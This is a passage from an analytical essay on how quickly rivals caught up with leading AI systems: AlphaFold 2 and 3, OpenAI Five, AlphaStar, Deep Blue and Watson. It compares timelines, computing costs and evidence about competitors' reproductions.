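Many people had been trying to predict protein structures for decades, which is a problem for Christiano's explanation of large leads. He could reply that the academic groups were weaker rivals than their numbers suggest, because money and staff were spread very thinly among them. Few could have hired a team of full-time software engineers, and most were competing with each other.

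Some richer organisations did take part. Tencent's tFold team finished sixth or seventh in 2020, depending on how CASP counts bad predictions, and an entry called BaiduUSA finished in the bottom half. Both companies had more than enough money, but the ranking doesn't show how many people they assigned to the problem.

In his 2018 article, AlQuraishi argued that academia had lost partly because the contest, held every two years, encouraged secrecy. Xu had a better way to predict distances, while Yang Zhang's group had a better way to turn predictions into a folded structure. Together, they might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. But each group kept its work to itself until the results came out, whereas DeepMind's researchers could share ideas every day.

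Academic laboratories also had almost no professional software engineers. AlQuraishi added in his 2020 account that students and young researchers come and go and need individual achievements for their careers. At DeepMind, experienced staff could stay on one problem for years and share the credit. The abstract describing AlphaFold 2 had 18 joint first authors.

He criticized drug companies even more harshly. They had far more to gain from protein structures than Google did, and some had private collections of structures for certain protein families that rivalled the public database. Yet he thought they had spent almost nothing on predicting structures. If he is right, the field had many small groups but little investment from the companies with the most obvious reason to fund it.

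These explanations came after the result, and some of them would have applied to any company that won. AlQuraishi himself thought DeepMind's organisation mattered less than the talent of the people on the team. He also doubted that DeepMind's approach would suit much of biology, where finding a good question is often harder than answering it.

Computing power doesn't seem to have been decisive. AlphaFold 2 trained on about 128 TPUs for several weeks. If that means four weeks, it used about ten TPU-years, compared with 41 for AlphaZero's training in Go, though the chips may have been of different generations. AlphaFold 2's training took a lot of computing for a university laboratory, but Tencent or a large drug company could easily have afforded it.

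### How rivals caught up with AlphaFold 2

DeepMind initially revealed much less about AlphaFold 2 than it had about the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi complained that its talk at the 2020 conference barely described the method. He could work out the main ideas but had to guess how they fitted together.

Baker's laboratory made its own guesses about how AlphaFold 2 worked, and in June 2021, less than seven months after the contest, it published RoseTTAFold. The system processed a protein's sequence, the distances between its amino acids and their 3D coordinates at the same time. It was much more accurate than any other system outside DeepMind, but less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

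On 15 July 2021, DeepMind published a full description of AlphaFold 2, with its code and trained parameters. The release ended DeepMind's practical advantage after seven and a half months, before any rival had independently matched AlphaFold 2.

OpenFold fully reproduced AlphaFold 2. DeepMind hadn't released its training code, so the OpenFold team wrote their own and trained a model from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. AlQuraishi, who in 2020 had warned academics about the risks of competing with DeepMind, helped to lead the project. OpenFold's paper appeared in November 2022, almost two years after the contest. Meta's ESMFold, also from 2022, used a language model trained on protein sequences, so it didn't need to search for related sequences. This made it much faster than AlphaFold 2 but generally less accurate.

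| What a rival had to do | Evidence | Time since November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Come close without DeepMind's full method | RoseTTAFold | Less than 7 months |
| Run AlphaFold 2 itself | DeepMind's release | 7.5 months |
| Match it by following DeepMind's paper | OpenFold | At most 24 months |
| Match it without the paper or code | No known case | Unknown |

The last row will probably stay empty, because DeepMind's release left other groups little reason to match AlphaFold 2 independently. Judging by RoseTTAFold, that might not have taken long. But Baker's laboratory already knew that very high accuracy was possible and had heard DeepMind outline its approach, advantages that other groups lacked when they prepared for the 2020 contest.

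The 24 months OpenFold took also make the work look harder than it was. The team had DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 2 for only the last 16 months, and some of the time may reflect a lack of urgency, since scientists who wanted accurate structures already had AlphaFold 2.

### CASP after AlphaFold 2

DeepMind didn't enter the next CASP contest, in 2022, but AlphaFold 2 still dominated it. The big improvement that year was in predicting protein complexes, in which two or more chains fit together. CASP attributes the recent advances mainly to deep learning, "particularly AlphaFold2 and other methods built around it".

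DeepMind had already released a version of AlphaFold for protein complexes before the 2022 contest. Other teams beat its predictions on just over a third of the complexes in the contest, mostly by finding better alignments, generating more candidate structures, or assembling large complexes from pieces that AlphaFold had predicted. A team could come first by using AlphaFold more skilfully than the others did, without building a model equal to it.

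The leads among these teams were also smaller. CASP's *Interdomain Predictions Analysis* ranks the 2022 teams by how well they placed a protein's domains relative to one another. The winner had 35.5 points and the runner-up 25.0, a much smaller ratio than DeepMind's in 2020. The comparison is rough because the 2022 ranking covers only 20 targets and uses a different formula.

By 2024, teams had little room left to improve on the original problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved, because teams had found the right overall fold for every target. Many had incorporated AlphaFold 3, which came out during the contest. CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau, so for 2026 they concentrated on harder problems, including antibodies and the binding of drug-like molecules.

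This seventeenth contest had 269 registered groups (CASP, 2026). The organisers arranged for a team called MassiveFold to give all entrants large sets of AlphaFold-based predictions for protein complexes. Entrants could try to choose the best predictions or improve on them.

The results came out in Rome at the end of November 2026. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had the best overall score for single proteins, for complexes, and for complexes involving antibodies or other immune proteins. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the most promising result.

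The article relies on the team's own account and gives no margins, so it doesn't show how far ahead EnsembleFold finished. It also doesn't list the prediction programs EnsembleFold uses. If AlphaFold is one of them, DeepMind's work may have contributed to the first-place result even though DeepMind didn't take part.

General-purpose AI models haven't replaced specialised ones for predicting protein structure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's latest models equalled or beat specialised ones on most of its protein tests, but were clearly weak at predicting a complete structure.

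### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. The model uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure.

This time DeepMind published a detailed description of the method but withheld the code and trained parameters. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which limited the number of predictions per day and didn't allow commercial use. After many researchers protested, DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and gave the parameters to academics who applied for them. Drug companies still couldn't use it freely, so they and their suppliers had good reason to want a substitute.

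Several soon appeared. The results in the table are those that each system's developers reported.

| System | Developer | First release | Time since AlphaFold 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Under 4 months | Comparable accuracy on proteins, DNA, RNA and common small molecules |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 months | 77% success in placing small molecules, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
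| Protenix | ByteDance | November 2024 | 6 months | Broadly comparable accuracy |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | 6 months | Comparable accuracy, with free commercial use |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and Recursion | June 2025 | 13 months | Also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds |
| OpenFold3 preview | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | Nearly 18 months | Not yet equal to AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule |

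Chai-1's advantage of one percentage point is too small to show that it was better, because the sampling error on a 77% success rate across 428 complexes is about two points. But the result suggests that a start-up had roughly equalled AlphaFold 3 on this task within four months, before DeepMind released any code.

HelixFold3 had appeared even earlier. Withholding the code therefore gave DeepMind only a few months' protection from teams that could afford to train their own model. These teams could follow the published method and train on experimental structures from the public Protein Data Bank. Companies that couldn't train their own had to wait longer, about six months, for Boltz-1, an equivalent system they could use and modify without restrictions.

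These rebuilds are evidence against the claim that outsiders can't easily reproduce a leader's system. They don't show that the rebuilders would have discovered the method themselves. They also show parity only with AlphaFold 3 as DeepMind published it in May 2024, and DeepMind or Isomorphic may have had a better system by autumn.

### Antibodies and private data

Antibodies are a harder test of whether rivals have surpassed AlphaFold 3. The part of an antibody that binds its target can evolve within weeks inside a single person's body. The antibody and its target therefore have no long shared history, and mostly lack the pairs of matching mutations across related species that made AlphaFold possible. CASP's organisers called immune complexes a major area of failure for current methods, although they had seen two promising approaches.

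In 2026 the developers of Protenix-v2, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE all claimed that their systems beat AlphaFold 3 at predicting the structures of complexes of antibodies and their targets. ESMFold2 is better known for its scale. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that it produced an open atlas that greatly increased the number of proteins with a predicted structure. The atlas's size shows that ESMFold2 is fast, but is little evidence of its accuracy on antibodies.

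Geodesic Intelligence made another claim in November. DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reports that the company's NovaAtom-Lite succeeded on 79% of antibody tests, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3. NovaAtom-Lite can make several predictions for the same complex and choose between them using its own confidence scores. More attempts make it more successful, so a fair comparison has to give both systems the same number. The figures are also the company's own, and companies can choose the test on which they look best.

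Four developers make similar claims, so at least one system has probably overtaken AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. Which one, and by how much, is less clear. Blind contests such as CASP are a better test than a developer's own benchmark, so the Nankai team's reported first place for immune complexes is stronger evidence than any of the developers' results.

Private data may matter more than a better model design. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that five drug companies had helped retrain OpenFold3 on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins bound to small molecules. Each company trained the model on its own computers and shared only the changes to the parameters.

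The researchers then tested the model on 1,056 structures. It made highly accurate predictions for more than half of them, compared with about a third for the original OpenFold3 and about 40% for Boltz-2. It also beat the versions that individual companies had trained on their own data alone. The study hasn't passed peer review, and outsiders can't freely test the model.

If the result holds up, it suggests a kind of lead that rivals would find much harder to close by reading a paper. The Protein Data Bank has more than 200,000 structures, but one participant in the project estimated that only about 10,000 show a protein with a drug-like molecule. A rival can copy a network design in months, but without access to thousands of confidential experiments it would have to repeat them, which would be slow and expensive.

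### IsoDDE

Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, announced its IsoDDE system in February 2026. The company said IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, which used cases unlike those in the training data. The company also claimed large improvements on antibodies and in predicting how strongly a molecule binds.

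Isomorphic published results for IsoDDE but not the method. It also didn't release the system, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests or run new ones.

Even if the figures are right, they compare IsoDDE with AlphaFold 3, which was 21 months old by then. Measuring Isomorphic's lead would require a comparison with the best rival system in February 2026. The significance of doubling a success rate also depends on the starting rate. Going from 20% to 40% leaves most cases unsolved, while going from 45% to 90% leaves only one in ten.

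Retraining OpenFold3 on confidential data raised its success rate from about a third to more than half without a new design, which suggests one way such a large gain could be made. Isomorphic works with large drug companies, but it hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell how much of IsoDDE's improvement comes from data, computing power or new ideas. A rival would need to know this to estimate how long it would take to catch up.

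No public result shows that anyone has matched IsoDDE. The 2026 claims about antibodies mostly compare systems with AlphaFold 3, and a system could easily beat AlphaFold 3 while remaining far behind IsoDDE. But a competitor may have matched IsoDDE privately, since drug companies have little reason to announce such a result.

Isomorphic could allow an independent test without revealing its method. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP more than seven months before publishing how it worked, and the assessors needed only the model's predictions.

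## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: leads that hardly anyone contested

In 2019 OpenAI's program became the first to beat the world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's became the first to reach the top league in StarCraft II. Both laboratories then moved on to other work, and few teams tried to match them. Drug companies wanted their own version of AlphaFold 3 because they could make money with it, but a second program that beats professionals at a video game is much less useful.

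In both games players act continuously instead of taking turns, and they see only the parts of the map near their own side's units.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A game takes about 45 minutes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game for each hero, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. For each decision, it received about 16,000 numbers describing the situation and chose from at least 8,000 possible actions.

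After that many decisions, the final result gives very little information about which ones were good. OpenAI therefore also rewarded the program for intermediate successes, such as collecting resources, and subtracted the rewards the opposing team had earned.

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an existing reinforcement learning method. Part of the program's network estimates how well it will do from each situation. Training makes actions that turn out better than estimated more likely in similar situations, and actions that turn out worse less likely. PPO limits how far a single update can change these probabilities, because a few lucky games could otherwise make a bad action much more likely. The program trained by playing against itself, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

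OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for Dota 2 but concluded that it had mainly needed scale (OpenAI, 2019). The program played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. Training took about 6.7 × 10^22 calculations, equivalent to about 770 days at 10^15 calculations per second (770 petaflop/s-days). At its peak, the system used 1,536 GPUs just to update the network.

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, OpenAI removed some items that let a player control several units at once, and the program bought items using handwritten rules. When OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes, the program played the new ones better than about 95% of human players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for its big match.

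In 2018 OpenAI Five lost to two teams at The International, the main annual Dota tournament. OpenAI then gave it eight times as much training, and on 13 April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A few days later OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

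The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) objected to the simplified rules and said the program could see the whole map. According to Berner and colleagues, it saw only what its own team could see. But it saw all of that at once, while a person has to click on different parts of the map.

### How AlphaStar learned

StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players, who gather resources, build bases and command armies of up to hundreds of units. Each chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. DeepMind's program AlphaStar could choose from about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

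AlphaStar's training began with imitation. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training a network on 971,000 recorded games to predict what the human player would do next. This alone put the program above 84% of ranked players.

Human games mattered because a beginner is unlikely to discover most good strategies by accident. A program that has learned to fight fairly well on the ground will probably use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training will discourage it from building them long before it learns to fly them. DeepMind started from the network that imitated human players and penalised later versions for straying too far from human play. In a smaller experiment, a version trained without human games had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used them fully. AlphaStar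 is therefore a poor example for Yudkowsky's argument that a newcomer can do without accumulated human knowledge.

The second stage was self-play, but ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. A program that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. StarCraft has many strategies that beat each other in this way.

DeepMind's solution was a league of programs with different jobs:

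- Main agents try to beat everyone, including old versions of themselves.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. If it finds one cheap trick that beats a main agent, the main agent will meet that trick again and again until it learns to defend against it. For many of their games, the main agents choose opponents by the rule

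chance of playing an opponent ∝ (1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's current win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly it prefers difficult ones. Suppose p is 2 and an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them about 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. It hardly wastes any games on the opponent it already knows how to beat.

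### From the first matches to the public ladder

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the StarCraft II program that January, after it had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, although TLO normally played Zerg.

Many players thought the matches were unfair. AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. Irpan (2019) describes a game in which MaNa built Dark Templars, which are invisible without special detectors. AlphaStar began building detectors the moment the Templars came into range, and Irpan thought no human could have reacted that quickly.

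The other complaint was about speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, but later added that AlphaStar's short bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Many of a professional's clicks also do nothing useful, so a program can get more done with fewer actions.

DeepMind also trained a version that had to use the in-game camera. It was almost as strong as the original on DeepMind's internal ratings, which DeepMind took as evidence that AlphaStar had won through better strategy. MaNa then beat the camera version in a live exhibition game. That version had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not explain the loss, but the result is a reason not to rely on the internal ratings. A reader of the StarCraft site TL.net suggested that the site's headline, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*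 (2019), should have given separate scores of 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it.

DeepMind answered most of the complaints with a new version. It used the in-game camera, could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races. Wünsch helped set the limits. DeepMind trained 12 agents on 32 TPUs each for 44 days, or about 46 TPU-years. That is slightly more than the 41 TPU-years used to train AlphaZero in Go, though the new version trained on newer chips.

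This AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, and finished above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. With about 90,000 ranked players there, up to 180 people may have ranked higher. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't show how AlphaStar would do against opponents who could play it repeatedly and study its habits. Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

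AlphaStar's lead over other programs was much clearer than its standing against human players. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no earlier StarCraft program had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. Researchers had held StarCraft competitions for years, but with modest resources. In 2018, a program made entirely of handwritten rules won one of the main competitions, which was played on the original StarCraft.

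### Who tried to match AlphaStar

Three Chinese companies built similar systems, and inspir.ai, in Beijing, was the first. At a conference, Wang and Peng (*SCC*, 2019) demonstrated a program that they said played at a competitive human level. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) later reported a stronger version, which beat each of two top professionals 2–0 in a live event. The company had started work around the time of DeepMind's first announcement, before it knew all the details of AlphaStar.

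Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) published Tencent's system, TStarBot-X, with its code and trained parameters. The last system, DI-star, was also open source. SenseTime (2022) said that DI-star had matched top professionals after five weeks of training and 100 million games, but gave no hardware figures. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists trained agents only for games between two Zerg players.

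| System | Date | What it played | Training | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaStar | January 2019 | Protoss, one map, no camera | 14 days, 16 TPUs per agent | 10–0 against two professionals |
| Final AlphaStar | October 2019 | All races, four maps, camera | 44 days, 384 TPUs | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| SCC | December 2020 | Terran | About a tenth of AlphaStar's computing | 4–0 against two professionals |
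| TStarBot-X | November 2020, revised 2021 | Zerg, one map, no camera | 57 days, 144 GPUs | 11–1 against two players from the top league |
| DI-star | June 2022 | Zerg | Five weeks, hardware not given | Equal to professionals, according to SenseTime |

SCC probably matched the first AlphaStar, which would make the catch-up time at most 23 months. But four games are weak evidence, because an evenly matched player would win four in a row one time in 16, compared with one time in 1,024 for ten in a row.

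None of the three matched the final AlphaStar. Each specialised in one race, and neither inspir.ai nor Tencent could enter its program on Battle.net, because that required permission from Blizzard, the game's publisher. DeepMind had worked with Blizzard since 2016. Without access to Battle.net, a rival with an equally good program might have been unable to show that it matched AlphaStar.

Tencent tested whether a smaller version of AlphaStar would work. Han and colleagues first copied DeepMind's league as closely as they could, but processed training data at a thirtieth of the speed. Within a few days the main agent settled on one of two early attacks and stopped exploring. They made progress by starting some exploiters from particular human strategies and adding a few handwritten rules, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after seeing enemy aircraft. So AlphaStar's method needed a lot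 of computing, but a team with less could partly compensate with human knowledge, as KataGo's developer had done in Go.

None of these companies seems to have been a serious rival. Tencent had plenty of money, but its researchers set out to learn what they could do with limited computing. The team at inspir.ai wanted to play at the highest level but had to economise at every stage. The two teams' papers have 11 and 12 authors, compared with 42 for AlphaStar's. SenseTime, which had its own large computing system, may have come closest, but it demonstrated DI-star three years after the first AlphaStar matches.

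### Dota 2 and Honor of Kings

It is uncertain whether any outside team has rebuilt OpenAI Five at full scale. OpenAI did so itself by training a new program, Rerun, from scratch, starting in May 2019, with the final version of its code and settings. Rerun took about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, a fifth of the original total, and won more than 98% of its games against the program that had beaten OG.

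OpenAI had spent much of the original computing on finding what worked and adapting to changes in the game. A rival that copied the finished design could have skipped much of that work, though without OpenAI's code it would probably have needed more computing than Rerun did.

The nearest parallel is Tencent's work on Honor of Kings, a mobile game it publishes that also has teams of five heroes. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program for one-against-one games that won best-of-five matches against five professionals, losing only one game. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program for full teams. Tencent reported that this program could beat top human players and that the results were statistically significant.

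Tencent went further than OpenAI in one respect, because its program could play 40 heroes instead of 17. If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes can form about 4.9 million pairs of teams, while 40 can form about 214 billion. The two programs played different games, so these results don't establish how long it took to catch up with OpenAI Five. They do show that a second company could build a similar system for a game it had a commercial interest in, within about 19 months of the match against OG.

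### Why the contest ended

OpenAI retired its program from competition two days after the match against OG, though it planned to keep using Dota 2 for research. It had chosen the game because existing methods seemed unable to solve it. After those methods turned out to work with more computing power, another victory would have taught OpenAI very little. DeepMind was less explicit about its reasons. Its second *AlphaStar* announcement (October 2019) described StarCraft as a training ground for methods it hoped to use on real-world problems.

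Rivals had even less reason to continue. The 2019 Dota championship had a prize pool of over $35 million, but it was for human teams, and the first company to beat the champions had already received the publicity. Chess programs, by contrast, had a regular championship that Stockfish's developers could win again every season.

Training was also expensive. TStarBot-X took about 197,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $400,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Running 30 times as many GPUs as TStarBot-X for AlphaStar's 44 days would cost about $9 million, not counting staff, failed attempts and the CPUs that ran the game. Google, Facebook or Tencent could have afforded this but would have gained little from it. Volunteers had far fewer options than in Go or chess. Even *mini AlphaStar*, a scaled-down rebuild, comes with a warning that people can hardly train it on a laptop.

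### How much a missing rival matters

If nobody tries to match OpenAI Five, the length of its lead can't show whether a good team would need six months or ten years to do so.

The absence of rivals could still be weak evidence that a task was hard, since companies may avoid problems they expect to fail at, but a failed attempt would be much stronger evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that a serious rival would try was 30% if the task was easy and 10% if it was hard. The chance that nobody tried would then be 70% or 90%, so the absence of rivals would raise the odds that the task was hard by a factor of only about 1.3. If a serious rival had tried for seven years and failed, and the chance of that was 2% for an easy task and 60% for a hard one, the odds would rise by a factor of 30.

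For this reason, the partial attempts are more informative than the years since 2019. SCC beat professionals with about a tenth of AlphaStar's compute, and Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with a fifth of its compute. Both suggest that a well-funded team could have caught up fairly quickly. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI tested this on the other's game, though each had the money and experience to try.

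## Deep Blue and Watson: earlier victories by a single team

OpenAI and DeepMind stopped working on Dota 2 and StarCraft II soon after winning, and IBM had already done much the same twice. Its chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and its question-answering system Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Neither used deep learning, so they help test whether large leads by a single team predate current methods.

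### How Deep Blue played chess

Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, as Stockfish later did, but ran on special hardware. Slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 16 chess chips per node, which examined an average of 200 million positions a second. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. All 480 together could therefore have examined about a billion, but Deep Blue averaged about a fifth of that, partly because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many chips.

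The chips also evaluated positions. An ordinary program slows down with each feature it has to check, such as a weak pawn, but a chip can check many at once. IBM's designers tried to include everything that chess books recommend, along with corrections for known weaknesses of computers. In their slides, they called chip speed "secondary" to fitting all of this on one chip.

### Deep Blue's rivals and the two matches

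Hsu started the project in 1985 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. His first machine, ChipTest, won the North American computer championship in 1987. Its successor, Deep Thought, was the first program to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, but it lost both games against Kasparov in 1989. By then its rivals included HiTech, also from Carnegie Mellon, and Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell that year.

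In the 1990s, the main competition came from small companies that sold chess programs for personal computers. One of these, Chess Genius, knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994. The next year another, Fritz, beat a prototype of Deep Blue at the World Computer Chess Championship. The prototype was much weaker than the 1997 machine, but IBM never entered the later version in a tournament against other programs, so nobody can say how large its lead was.

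Kasparov won the first match, in February 1996, by 4–2. For the rematch, IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed, improved its evaluation of positions and hired more grandmasters as advisers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*, Campbell was confident that the new version was much better, but the team still didn't expect it to win.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, a score that corresponds to a rating difference of about 58 Elo points. If Kasparov had won the last game, he would have won the match by the same score. He had prepared without access to Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM could study hundreds of his. He demanded another match, but IBM declined. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Deep Blue never competed again. IBM's *Deep Blue* says the machine went to the Smithsonian museum in Washington.

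### When ordinary computers caught up

With Deep Blue in a museum, later programs could only show their strength against the same kind of human opponent.

| Date | Computer | Opponent | Computer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue, 480 special chips | Kasparov, world champion | 3½–2½ |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3–3 |
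| November 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Hydra, special hardware | Michael Adams, ranked seventh | 5½–½ |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz, two ordinary processors | Kramnik, world champion | 4–2 |

Catching up with Deep Blue took nine and a half years if parity means beating the reigning champion in a match on an ordinary computer, or less than five and a half if a draw is enough. Hydra doesn't count for either date because, like Deep Blue, it used special hardware. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it combined a cluster of ordinary processors with FPGA cards, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

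The shorter estimate is probably closer to the truth. Kasparov scored two and a half points in six games against Deep Blue and only half a point more in six against Deep Junior. Conditions had also come to favour the human player more. Kramnik had several months to practise against the program he would face in the 2002 match, and during the match he could adjourn long games overnight and analyse them with his own copy of Fritz. In 2006 he lost a game by overlooking a checkmate in one move. A draw in that game would have made the final score 3½–2½, the same as in 1997.

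These dates are upper limits, because matches against champions were expensive and rare, and a program might have reached Deep Blue's level years before anyone arranged one. In 1998 a PC program, Rebel 10, beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, by 5–3. But six of the eight games were fast, and Anand won the two slow games by 1½–½.

The delay also did not necessarily reflect the difficulty of the task. Companies selling chess programs had good reason to improve them, but their customers owned PCs, so there was little money in matching IBM's supercomputer. They could wait for faster processors instead.

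### What came from hardware and what from software

Speed had mattered in Hsu's early machines. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 *BYTE* magazine article, gives ChipTest's speed as 50,000 positions a second and says the machine could not come close to beating a world champion. Deep Blue was 4,000 times as fast. The same article puts Chessmaster 5000, a leading PC program of 1997, at 20,000 positions a second at most, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

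Later programs didn't need to match that speed. Deep Junior examined about three million positions a second in 2003, and Deep Fritz examined eight million in 2006, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, a performance rating of 2,898, while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. ChipTest had examined more than that over twenty years earlier, so faster hardware can't explain why Pocket Fritz 4 played so much better than ChipTest.

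The rating is imprecise because Pocket Fritz dropped only half a point against opponents well below the world's best, and Elo ratings are unreliable at such lopsided scores. Still, the comparison suggests that IBM used hardware to reach a level that programmers later reached mainly with better software. IBM's lead was partly a head start in computing power, which rivals could overcome without learning how Deep Blue's chips worked.

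Hsu expected special chips to remain useful. In 1999 he estimated that a redesigned chip could examine 30 million positions a second and might beat the world champion when installed in a desktop PC or even a laptop. Deep Fritz later beat the world champion on a desktop PC, but it used standard processors.

### How Watson answered a question

IBM then looked for another contest. David Ferrucci, who led the project, described the aim of capturing the public's imagination as "The Next Deep Blue" in his slides *Building Watson* (2010). His team chose *Jeopardy!*, in which three contestants hear a clue and compete to press a buzzer first. A correct response earns the clue's value, and a wrong one loses the same amount.

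IBM called Watson's underlying design DeepQA. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe how it works:

1. Watson analyses the clue, looking for the kind of answer it requires (a country, say, or a film) and for puns or separate parts.
2. It searches its stored encyclopedias, news articles and databases, and extracts several hundred candidate answers. It had no internet access during play. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues.
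3. Quick tests reduce these to about 100.
4. For each remaining candidate, Watson searches again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs judge the evidence it finds.
5. Watson merges different names for the same answer, then uses a model trained on old clues to rank the answers and estimate the probability that the best one is correct.
6. It decides whether to press the buzzer.

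To answer one clue, Watson had to identify who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974. It found a sentence about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. A scorer that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, since both names were in the sentence. Another scorer compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence, and gave Nixon a higher score because he received the pardon. Other scorers checked dates and places, so for a clue about somebody who took a job in 1594, Watson could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

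The probability estimate matters because contestants don't have to answer. If the probability of being right is *p* and the clue is worth *V* dollars, the expected gain from answering is

pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V

A *Jeopardy!* contestant gains a clue's value for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one, so answering gains money on average when the chance of being right is above 50%. At 85%, answering a $1,000 clue gains an average of $700. Watson's rule for when to answer also took the state of the game into account, since a contestant who is far behind may need to gamble.

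Watson needed two hours per clue on a single processor. Most of the work could run in parallel, so IBM spread it over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

### Watson's lead over other systems

Ferrucci (2013) recalls that the match took place at IBM's laboratory on 14 January 2011, after almost four years of work. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, according to PBS's *Watson Wins* (2011). Jennings had once won 74 games in a row.

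The match was less one-sided than the winnings suggest. HPCwire's *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series* (2011) reports that Jennings led the second game by $15,000 to $6,273 at one point. Winnings also depend on bets and on speed at the buzzer. Ferrucci and his colleagues had warned before the match that one or two games would not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions.

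The DeepQA team also tested two other systems on *Jeopardy!* clues: PIQUANT, which four people at IBM had developed over six years, and OpenEphyra, an open-source system mainly from Carnegie Mellon. Each answered fewer than 15% of the clues correctly, while DeepQA was already above 50% in 2008. But the team had spent only four weeks adapting PIQUANT and hardly any time on OpenEphyra.

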